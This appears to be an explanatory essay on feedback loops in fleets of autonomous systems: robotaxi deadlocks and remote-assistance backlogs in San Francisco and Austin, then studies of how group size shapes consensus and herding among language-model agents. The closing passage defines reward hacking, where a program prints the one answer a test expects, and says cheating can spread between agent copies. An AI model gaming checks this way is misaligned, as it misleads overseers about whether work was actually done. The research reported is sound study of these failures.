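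If two cars face each other and each edges forward with probability ½, exactly one moves in half of all rounds. The chance that they are still stuck is about 3% after five rounds and about 0.1% after ten. The probability has to suit the number of cars, as in the bar problem. With eight cars, exactly one moves in only 3% of rounds if each moves with probability ½, compared with 39% if each moves with probability ⅛.

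A random pause is probably better than a random movement, because unpredictable movements are unwelcome on a street with pedestrians. Each car waits for a random time and goes if the other has not yet moved. If a car takes half a second to notice that the other has started, and the pauses range evenly from 0 to 5 seconds, the two pauses will be too close together 19% of the time. A range of 0 to 10 seconds cuts this to about 10% but makes the waits longer. The routers' timers also had to vary widely.

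In a dead end, the car nearest the exit also has to leave before the others can move, and a coin toss may pick a different car. Robotaxis blocked one another during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that clearing such gridlock could mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

A priority rule can depend on position. California's vehicle code, for example, requires a driver going down a narrow hill to yield to one coming up. An operator could add a rule for its own fleet, perhaps letting the car with the lower serial number go first, but the cars would have to recognise one another and exchange numbers. In 2024 Waymo said it wanted an identification feature, which would be a first step towards this.

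### The Austin standoffs

Robotaxis from different companies can also block one another, so identical rules are not the only cause of deadlock. In October 2026 a Waymo, a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox, and a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, got stuck together on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way confrontation on film, after earlier ones between two cars.

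The three cars ran different companies' software and sensed the road differently. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that a Waymo uses laser scanners and radar, while a Cybercab has neither and relies on eight cameras. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and repeated attempts did not clear the road.

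The simple symmetry argument therefore doesn't explain this standoff, because one car advanced and another retreated, as they should after a tie-break. 快科技 calls it a decision deadlock and blames it on different companies' cars having no way to negotiate. That may be right, but only the person filming described the cars' moves, and neither account includes an explanation from any of the companies. The street may instead have been too narrow, or the third car may have stood where the Cybercab needed to go.

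A second Austin standoff followed within about a week. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while another Waymo waited right behind the Cybercab. The Cybercab's passenger said that the first Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. If so, one car's mistake began the standoff, and the Waymo behind left the Cybercab no room to reverse. A human driver waiting there would also have blocked the Cybercab, but might have moved when someone waved.

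The October standoff suggests that different policies prevent a blockage only if the differences fit together. A philosopher who starts with the right fork helps because the others start with the left, and two drivers on a hill get past each other because they follow the same rule, which gives them opposite roles. This is easier to arrange within one fleet than across several. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KTVU that engineers can send a software fix to every vehicle in a fleet immediately. Waymo could therefore give all of its cars one tie-break rule, but Waymo, Zoox and Tesla would have to agree on a rule for the street in Austin.

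## When every vehicle asks for help at once

One of Waymo's remote assistants can serve many robotaxis because few of the cars need help at the same moment. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Some invented percentages show why this usually works. If each of 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 30 need it at any moment and the number almost never exceeds 50, so 70 people are plenty. But if something raises the share to 10% among 800 cars in one city, those cars alone need 80 people. Like the depot's chargers, the staff are a limited resource, so a car's wait depends on how many others need help, including cars it never encounters on the road.

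### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and stays stopped until it gets an answer.

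Waymo (2026) gave its account in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and for the first few hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling cars back to the depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its taxi service and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

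Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, or about two per car. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A spokesman told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, which fits the percentage. KQED's figure of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis seems to mistake stops for cars. Waymo also reported in a blog post that December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. That total may well count a crossing as successful even if the car waited ten minutes for an answer first.

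The delays affected emergency services. A city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. At the March hearing, city supervisors watched video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). First responders moved two of the cars by hand.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that, at a conference with the regulator on 9 January, Waymo representative Jack Stoddard conceded that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but withheld the number of stops and the timeline as trade secrets. Waymo disclosed both three weeks later.

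### What the regulator counts as a stoppage

The count of 1,593 uses the definition of a *stoppage event* in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A stoppage event occurs when a robotaxi has stopped, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for a set time. Outside assistance can be guidance from a remote assistant or help from someone who comes in person, such as a technician or a firefighter. Companies must report each event of two minutes or more individually, and report monthly averages for all events of 30 seconds or more.

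A routine wait at a red light does not count as a stoppage, but if the car then gets stuck, the stoppage is timed from when the car first stopped. A car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then needs another 40 seconds to get help has a reportable stop of more than two minutes, even though it was stuck for only 40 seconds.

Waymo adds that not all the stops were related to dark lights. Some may have been caused by erratic drivers, heavier traffic, a congested merge, or yielding behind another stationary vehicle. It also says that without an expert review of each stop, no one can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it got. The total is therefore probably too high as a count of cars stranded by dark lights. It also doesn't show how long each disruption lasted, because a two-minute pause and an hour-long blockage each count once. The commission had asked how long the stoppages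 lasted before anyone took corrective action, but Waymo gave the timeline without any durations.

The regulator can learn little about how well Waymos handle dark traffic lights from a Waymo that stopped behind a stationary vehicle. But if the vehicle in front was also a Waymo, stops like this could turn a long queue for help into a feedback loop.

### An illustrative queue

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how fast its staff answered them, so the numbers in this example are invented, and the real ones were probably smaller. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 40, but a power cut raises the number they receive to 80. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

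If arrivals fall back to 40 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by 20 requests a minute and clear it in another half hour. This is a serious overload, and the cars affect one another, since each request lengthens the wait for the others. But there is no feedback loop yet, because the waiting cars don't create further requests.

Suppose instead that a waiting car sometimes blocks another robotaxi, which then asks for help as well. Let each waiting car cause 0.05 new requests a minute, or one every 20 minutes. If *B* cars are waiting and *A* requests a minute come from other causes, then

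change in B per minute = A + 0.05B − 60

Once *A* is back at 40, a backlog of 400 stays constant, because 400 waiting cars cause 20 new requests a minute, which use up the spare capacity. A smaller backlog shrinks to zero, while a larger one keeps growing even though the power cut no longer adds requests.

The blocking also speeds up growth during the surge itself, so the backlog passes 400 after about 14 minutes instead of 20. The length of the surge then decides the outcome:

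| Surge of 80 requests a minute lasts | Cars waiting at its end | After arrivals return to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 259 | the backlog clears in 21 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 366 | the backlog clears in 49 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 447 | the backlog grows to about 1,340 in an hour |

In a real city, the growth ends when every car in the area is waiting. Recovery would be slow if a manager ended the surge after 13 minutes, and there would be no recovery if it took 15.

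Mild blocking is enough because ordinary requests already take up two-thirds of the staff's time. At the threshold, a new request waits a little under seven minutes, and in that time its car causes only a third of another request. The threshold equals the spare capacity divided by the number of new requests each waiting car causes per minute. Raising capacity from 60 to 70 requests a minute raises the threshold from 400 cars to 600. Halving the blocking instead, or cutting ordinary requests from 40 to 20 a minute, raises it to 800.

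### Metastable failures in computing

Software engineers call this behaviour a *metastable failure*. Nathan Bronson and his colleagues described such failures in 2021. A system stays overloaded after the event that triggered the overload has passed, because the overload itself generates more work. A common cause is programs resending requests when a database doesn't answer in time, for example within a second. If a brief network fault delays many answers, many programs resend their requests, which delays the answers further and causes more programs to resend. After engineers repair the network, the database can still be fully occupied with requests that have already timed out.

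Bronson and colleagues call a system *vulnerable* if it is running normally but a large enough shock would push it into a lasting overload. The help desk in the example is vulnerable at its usual 40 requests a minute, even with nobody waiting. They note that operators often run systems in this state on purpose, because the extra capacity needed to avoid it would sit idle most of the time. Bronson and colleagues treat the loop, not the trigger, as the root cause, since many different triggers can start the same failure.

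To end a metastable failure, engineers usually have to cut the load well below its normal level for a while, for example by turning users away. A robotaxi company can do something similar by suspending its service and getting cars off the road, as Waymo did at 5:55 pm.

### Whether blocked cars added to the backlog

Waymo has said that in San Francisco a surge of requests for help led to slow answers, and that cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Further requests from cars blocked by the waiting ones would complete the loop, but nobody has published evidence of this.

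There are signs that robotaxis block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith found it striking that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others, and wrote that he had experienced this himself. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. A robotaxi that waits behind another lengthens the jam, but it adds to the backlog of requests only if it asks for help, and Waymo's filing does not separate such requests from the rest.

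The timing also suggests that the system crossed a threshold, because the cars coped with dark traffic lights for several hours and then the trouble came quickly. There are simpler explanations, though. The outage may have spread, or more people may have wanted rides. Night had also fallen, since the sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December, and a dark junction may be harder for a car to judge at night. The clearest sign of a metastable failure is an overload that outlasts its trigger. That evening couldn't have shown this, because lights were still out when Waymo suspended its service, and thousands of customers still had no power on the Monday.

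Smith speculated about other explanations. The cars may have lost their wireless connection, as robotaxis in Wuhan probably did three months later, or their software may have rejected the remote assistants' proposals. He also suspected that robotaxi companies sort and assign requests badly when there are more than the staff can handle, which could cause "spiraling delays" worse than the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo later described a backlog, which is consistent with this explanation, and has not mentioned a lost connection.

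The records that would settle the question probably exist. The California Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report the start and end times of each stop of two minutes or more, its coordinates, and whether the car was blocking a lane or a junction. An analyst could use these details to check whether new stops kept appearing behind existing ones. But when Waymo disclosed the December total, it explicitly maintained its claim that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

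### Operational failure or novel event

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many robotaxis needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. According to Waymo's timeline, it did so 55 minutes after the surge in requests. A high share of the stops ended with the car driving on, which supports Koopman's view because it suggests that most of the cars needed only an answer or a clear road.

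Waymo described the circumstances to the regulator as "a novel challenge" and argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. The problem was foreseeable, although its scale may well have been new to the company, whose procedure had worked in smaller outages. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport.

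Waymo's explanation also points to the size of the fleet. The company said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. With a few dozen cars, such a rule takes a few minutes of somebody's time, even in a blackout, but with hundreds it can produce more requests than the staff can handle. The failure seems to be at least partly one of driving policy, because the instruction to stop and wait for an answer is part of that policy, and much of the repair was a change to it.

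### The fixes

By the end of January, Waymo had set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff could respond sooner. It could also mark a region as having a power cut and tell its cars. According to Wang, Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said at the March hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added.

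In the illustrative queue, earlier alerts shorten the surge and extra staff raise the capacity. Marking the region probably helps most, because it prevents requests that staff would otherwise have to answer. But it works only for power cuts, and an earthquake, a flood or a large crowd would also leave the cars unsure. Waymo has announced no change to the way its cars block one another, so another event could still start the loop. The new rule is also less cautious than the old one, and the company has published no data on how often an assistant's answer kept a car from crossing at a bad moment.

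San Francisco's emergency management and fire departments also asked Waymo to build their avoid-the-area notices into its software, so that its cars would stay out of emergency scenes. Cooper couldn't commit to this at the hearing. A state law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

### The Fourth of July 2026

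Three days after that deadline, more than 100,000 people came to the northern end of San Francisco to watch fireworks on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) describes a long line of them blocking Edie Road, which leads to one of the park's roundabouts. More than 30 others blocked a parking area for hours.

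Waymo told KQED that many of its cars drove away once the traffic cleared, but that others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. It declined to give numbers.

Flat batteries can also create a feedback loop. A stationary electric car still uses power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it uses 3 kW. A two-hour jam then strands every robotaxi that entered it with less than 6 kWh. If those cars block the road for a third hour, robotaxis that entered with less than 9 kWh are stranded too, and they may block the road for even longer. An electric car with a human driver loses charge in the same way, but the driver can pull onto the verge before the battery is empty.

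More remote assistants would not have helped the cars with flat batteries. Most of the cars that stopped in December could drive on after a delay, but these needed tow trucks, which presumably had to get through the same jam. Koopman said in ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that cars that still had charge faced the old problem, because a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 stuck cars at once. Many people in the area also reported losing mobile phone service, which could have cut the cars off from help altogether, although Waymo has not said that it did.

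Accounts differ on how much the robotaxis added to the gridlock. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*). The city's transport agency apologised for delays to its own services and said its system could not handle so many people. Uber, a competitor, wrote to the city's supervisors that Waymos had obstructed a few key roads. It reported that at 9 pm, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, twice the share on a busy day the previous October. That figure measures the congestion but not its cause. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants state regulators to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events, but Barmann reports that he called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things".

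Mayor Daniel Lurie did not mention Waymo in his first statement. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that later in July he wrote to the state's transport secretary about both the power cut and the fireworks. In his account, the cars were struggling with the crowds and traffic before the fireworks began, and by the end they had stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill. He asked that companies prove their cars can cope with major events before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had already supported other large events, including World Cup matches.

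Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, described a "chain reaction" in which the first robotaxi in a line can't determine how to proceed and the rest "turn into paperweights", blocking the road. He gave no dates or numbers, and his union is campaigning for tighter regulation. The order in which the cars stopped on Edie Road would show whether one stuck car immobilised the rest on the Fourth of July.

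## How group size changes what language-model agents agree on

Agents that work together often have to agree on one option where several would do, such as a name for a function or a format for dates. Once most of them use one option, the rest have a reason to switch to it, and every switch strengthens that reason. This feedback loop is usually harmless, but it can lead a fleet to a choice that few of its members would have made alone. The number of agents affects which option they settle on and whether they agree at all.

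### From a slight leaning to a near-certain result

Imagine copies of a model that each pick option A 55% of the time when they have nothing else to go on. They all make a first choice independently, then all adopt whichever option is more common. The group agrees on A whenever A wins the first round:

| Agents | Chance that the group agrees on A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
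| 1,001 | 99.9% |

When identical agents share a mild preference for one of two options, chance often outweighs that preference in a small group. In a large group, chance averages out, and the agents' tendency to follow the majority then turns a lead of a few points into full agreement. A tester who questioned one copy would find a mild preference and might not guess that a thousand copies would almost never settle on the other option.

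Real agents seldom hold a vote like this. They usually see only some of the others' choices, and they revise their own many times.

### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement with a *naming game*, in which agents can come to share a word without a leader. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what the other picked, and remembers only its last five encounters. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner.

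All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The team chose eleven word pairs that tend to bring out bias in language models, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall". The team considered a group to have agreed once at least 98% of its recent encounters were matches.

Querying a language model for every choice would have cost too much in large groups. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories, so the team measured how likely each model was to pick each word given each memory. They then simulated agents that drew their choices from those probabilities. The simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's account of the study for a university.

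The results for very large groups therefore depend on how closely the simulation matches live models. In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the two in smaller groups and found a close match for all three combinations of model and word pair they checked. They also compared Phi-4's simulated and live choices for 64 memories and found a statistically significant difference in four, about as many as chance would produce.

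### Biases that interaction amplifies, creates or reverses

In groups of 24 agents, interaction strengthened one preference, created another and reversed a third. Llama and GPT-4o agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups agreed on "Mexican" more often than that leaning would suggest. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African", and agents that initially leaned towards "straight" formed groups that favoured "gay".

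The voting example explains only the amplified bias. The created and reversed biases probably come from the agents' memories. Flint and colleagues define an agent's individual bias by its first choice, when its memory is empty. After a few encounters, the prompt contains a history, and the model may lean differently. If an agent picks either word half the time at first, but picks A 60% of the time once it has seen both words equally often, the group drifts towards A although no agent began with a preference. If the first choice leans towards B instead, the drift can reverse that bias. Flint and colleagues also consider the build-up of memories crucial.

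The direction of the drift depends on the model. Individual agents had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his" in all four models, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". A test of only single agents' first choices would have missed this difference.

### The critical size

Larger groups were more predictable with every model and word pair. The figures for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", which had no initial preference, show how fast this can happen:

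| Agents | Agreed groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The *critical size* is the number of agents above which every group that agrees settles on the same word. It was two for Llama with "short" and "tall" but around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Group size can also change the direction of a bias. Llama's leaning towards "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more.

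In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few encounters soon fills most of the agents' memories, so the word they agree on largely reflects their first choices. In a large group, a lucky streak can't fill that many memories, so the group stays mixed for longer. This gives the agents' responses to mixed memories time to determine the outcome, and those responses favor the same word in every run.

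Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large group with a *mean-field* equation, which tracks the share of agents in each condition instead of following each agent:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory *k*, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term removes agents whose memory changes in an encounter, and the double sum adds those that end up with memory *k*. The equation is deterministic, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome.

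The group can settle into a state where every memory contains only A, or one where every memory contains only B. To test whether each state is stable, the team calculated whether a small deviation from it shrinks or grows. For most models and word pairs, either both states were stable or only the winning word's state was. When both are stable, the starting point determines which one the group reaches, and a group that starts with empty memories reaches the winning word's state.

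The equation also explains why some groups never agree. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so large groups stayed mixed. Large Llama groups also had trouble agreeing on "old" or "young". So even in this experiment, adding agents sometimes prevented agreement.

The main pattern held when the team changed the payoffs, the memory length and the randomness of the models' choices. A created bias also grew with group size when agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, though the team has not yet tested reversal in that version. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values.

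### The majority force

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) let each agent see the whole group but gave it no reward for agreeing. The study covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released in 2024 or earlier. *Science Advances* published it in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

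Half the agents start with one opinion and half with the other. The opinions are letters, such as "k" and "z", which the researchers randomly swap during a run to cancel any preference for a letter. One agent at a time receives a list of all the others and their current opinions, and replies with the opinion it chooses. It has no memory and can't see its own previous opinion.

The group's lead for A is

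m = (N_A − N_B)/N

Here N_A agents support A, N_B support B, and *N* is the size of the group. The lead runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent picks A closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 an agent tosses a fair coin, and at very high values it always joins the majority. With β = 2 and 60% of the group supporting A, the lead is 0.2 and an agent picks A about 69% of the time.

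Physicists use the same curve for a simple model of a magnet. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the rest, while heat flips it at random. In hot iron the directions cancel out, but below a critical temperature most atoms point the same way and the iron is magnetic. A high β corresponds to a low temperature. The analogy is only mathematical and doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

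If each agent picks A with probability P(m), the new lead averages 2P(m) − 1, which is tanh(βm). The lead therefore stops changing, on average, when

m = tanh(βm)

This is the mean-field equation for the majority force, in which each agent responds only to the group's average. When the lead m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so β is the feedback loop's gain.

When β = 0.8, a group that starts with 80% support for A, a lead of 0.6, gradually loses its majority. After all the agents choose again, the lead falls to tanh(0.48), or 0.45. It falls to 0.34, 0.27 and 0.21 in the next rounds and continues towards zero, the only solution of the equation.

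With β = 1.5, a group with only 55% support for A has a lead of 0.1, which grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.44 and levels off at 0.86. About 93% of the agents then support A. Had B been slightly ahead, B would have ended with 93%. (De Marzo and colleagues' agents chose one at a time, which makes the change more gradual but doesn't alter where it ends.)

### Where full agreement breaks down

In this experiment, De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as agreeing only when every agent held the same opinion at the same moment, so a 93% majority did not qualify. Full agreement gets harder to reach as a group grows. With β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent at any time. A group of 20 often has moments with no dissenters, but a group of 1,000 has about 21 at any time and practically never reaches zero.

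When β is high, the chance that an agent goes against a unanimous group is about e^(−2β), so *N* agents produce about N e^(−2β) dissenters. Setting this to one gives the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive by a more careful route:

β = ½ ln N

A group of 50 needs a majority force of about 2.0 to agree fully within a reasonable time, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. The time to agree grows logarithmically with group size above the threshold and exponentially below it.

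The majority force also falls in most models as the list gets longer. Together, the two effects give each model a maximum group size: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. Some models exceeded the 150 to 300 people often given as the limit for informal human groups. However, ScienceAlert points out that people coordinate through relationships and shared goals, which these agents did not have.

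In one demonstration, researchers split 150 Llama agents into small, stable groups over ten rounds. Whenever a group failed to agree in the time allowed, the researchers divided it by opinion and ran each part again.

Researchers disagree about why longer lists weaken the majority force. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the effect to perception, because models recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length but got worse at recognising a narrow one as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between short and long lists in simple counting tasks, and concluded that the social setting and the prompt were responsible. Both findings could be right if a model counts well when asked to count but doesn't count when asked for its opinion. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* also places the critical size where β falls to 1 and even a partial majority disappears,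 so a group may be too large for unanimity but still well below this limit.

### A majority against the agents' own leaning

Most real choices are not between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political. The equation becomes

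m = tanh[β(m + h)]

where *h* is the agents' leaning, positive if they prefer A. Let β be 2 and *h* be 0.2. An agent that sees an even split picks A 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly ends with about 99% support for A. But if more than about 72% of the group supports B at the start, the majority force outweighs the leaning and support for B settles at about 94%. With a leaning of 0.3, this second outcome disappears and the group always returns to A.

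Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group kept it. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always settled on the opinion they leaned towards, whatever the starting split. Gemma groups could get stuck on the opinion they leaned against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

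Agents that join a group temporarily can change its majority opinion even after they leave. The team added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, and the 50 kept that opinion after the newcomers had left. No agent remembered the newcomers, so the only record of their influence was the list of current opinions, which was enough to sustain the new majority.

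The design probably exaggerates how easily this happens. An agent that can't see its own last opinion has little besides the list to base its next opinion on, and the models that can reason before answering ran with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum.

Agents can also agree without influencing each other. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed small models on a grid and separately estimated the strength of their bias and of their neighbours' influence. Bias was usually stronger, by a factor of about eight for Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature tested. Most of the apparent consensus came from agents separately following the same preference rather than from a feedback loop.

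### Herding over songs

The best way to tell shared taste from influence is to run the same group with and without letting its members see each other's choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They followed the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown bands.

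The agents chose among 48 songs that the researchers had generated for the experiment. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. All the agents in a group ran on one model, but each had its own age, gender, country and taste in music. For every model, 1,440 agents chose independently, which gave a baseline for each song's appeal. The team also ran 16 parallel worlds of 720 agents, in which each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far. Eight worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended first.

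Without the counts, two groups of 720 agents made almost identical recommendations overall. With them, parallel worlds made different songs popular, and recommendations moved away from the baseline in every model. The first 30 agents had a lasting influence. In the ranked worlds, Hashemi and colleagues compared how closely songs' later popularity followed those agents' recommendations with how closely popularity in the whole world followed the baseline:

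| Group (ranked lists) | Correlation with the first 30 agents | Correlation with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| People in Music Lab | 0.72 | 0.56 |

In Gemma's worlds, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and the songs' own appeal hardly mattered.

People herded less than the language models on most measures. When only counts were visible, the models' recommendations moved, on average, about nine times as far from the baseline as people's downloads had, and with ranked lists they moved four times as far. Human choices also tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first, while the language models showed no consistent recovery. But the more capable models herded less, and with ranked lists Gemini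 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

The comparison with people is only rough, because they listened to different songs, decided how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much more reliable, because everything else stayed the same.

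### Whether the task or the model makes the difference

Larger groups became more predictable in the naming game, but failed to agree when agents chose from a list. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Flint and colleagues mainly studied which word a group agrees on, while De Marzo and colleagues studied whether it agrees at all. As a group grows, it could become less likely to agree but more likely to pick the same word each time it does. De Marzo and colleagues' first experiment could not have produced a predictable winner at any group size, because the random swapping removed the bias that would have decided the winner.

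The tasks also differ in whether group size changes how much an agent sees. In the naming game, an agent sees five encounters regardless of group size. In the list experiment, each added agent lengthens the prompt, which changes how the model responds.

All three main studies used GPT-4o, so we can roughly compare their tasks with the model held constant. When GPT-4o agents chose from a list, groups stopped reaching full agreement at about 80 agents, but in the naming game, simulated groups of 1,000 all settled on "African". In the song experiment, parallel worlds of 720 agents diverged. The studies' settings differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain these different results. The task therefore seems to determine whether a larger group becomes predictable or fails to agree, while the model largely determines the size at which this happens. The options also matter, since large Llama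 groups could agree on some word pairs and not on others.

In the song experiment, 720 agents were not necessarily enough for luck to average out. Each agent acted only once and the counts never expired, so early luck stayed visible. An urn works similarly if it starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. After 720 draws, every possible number of added red balls is equally likely, and the same is true after 72,000. In the naming game, an early lead can fade because all the agents start without information and new encounters push old ones out of memory. Hashemi and colleagues did not vary the size of their influence worlds, so nobody knows whether larger ones would have been more alike.

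De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make agreement easier, according to Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), and the naming game, which rewarded agents for matching, fits this. But a shared goal is not always enough. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer had agents try to agree on a number when no agent had a preferred number. Even without saboteurs, they did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time.

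The studies also seem to disagree about more capable models, which followed the majority more closely in De Marzo and colleagues' first experiment but herded less over songs. This is probably because the agents had no basis for preferring one letter to another but could judge a song by its lyrics. Many decisions in a fleet's work fall between these cases. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. A more capable model might avoid the function if it compares it with the alternatives, but it may follow the majority more faithfully than a weaker model if it treats the choice as a convention.

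## How cheating spreads between copies of a model

Coding agents sometimes copy an inefficient function because it is common in the codebase, which wastes some computing time. They can also copy a way of cheating. *Reward hacking* is passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. For example, a program that should sort any list might print the one answer the test expects. *Contagion* occurs when agents adopt a behaviour because they see other agents do it.

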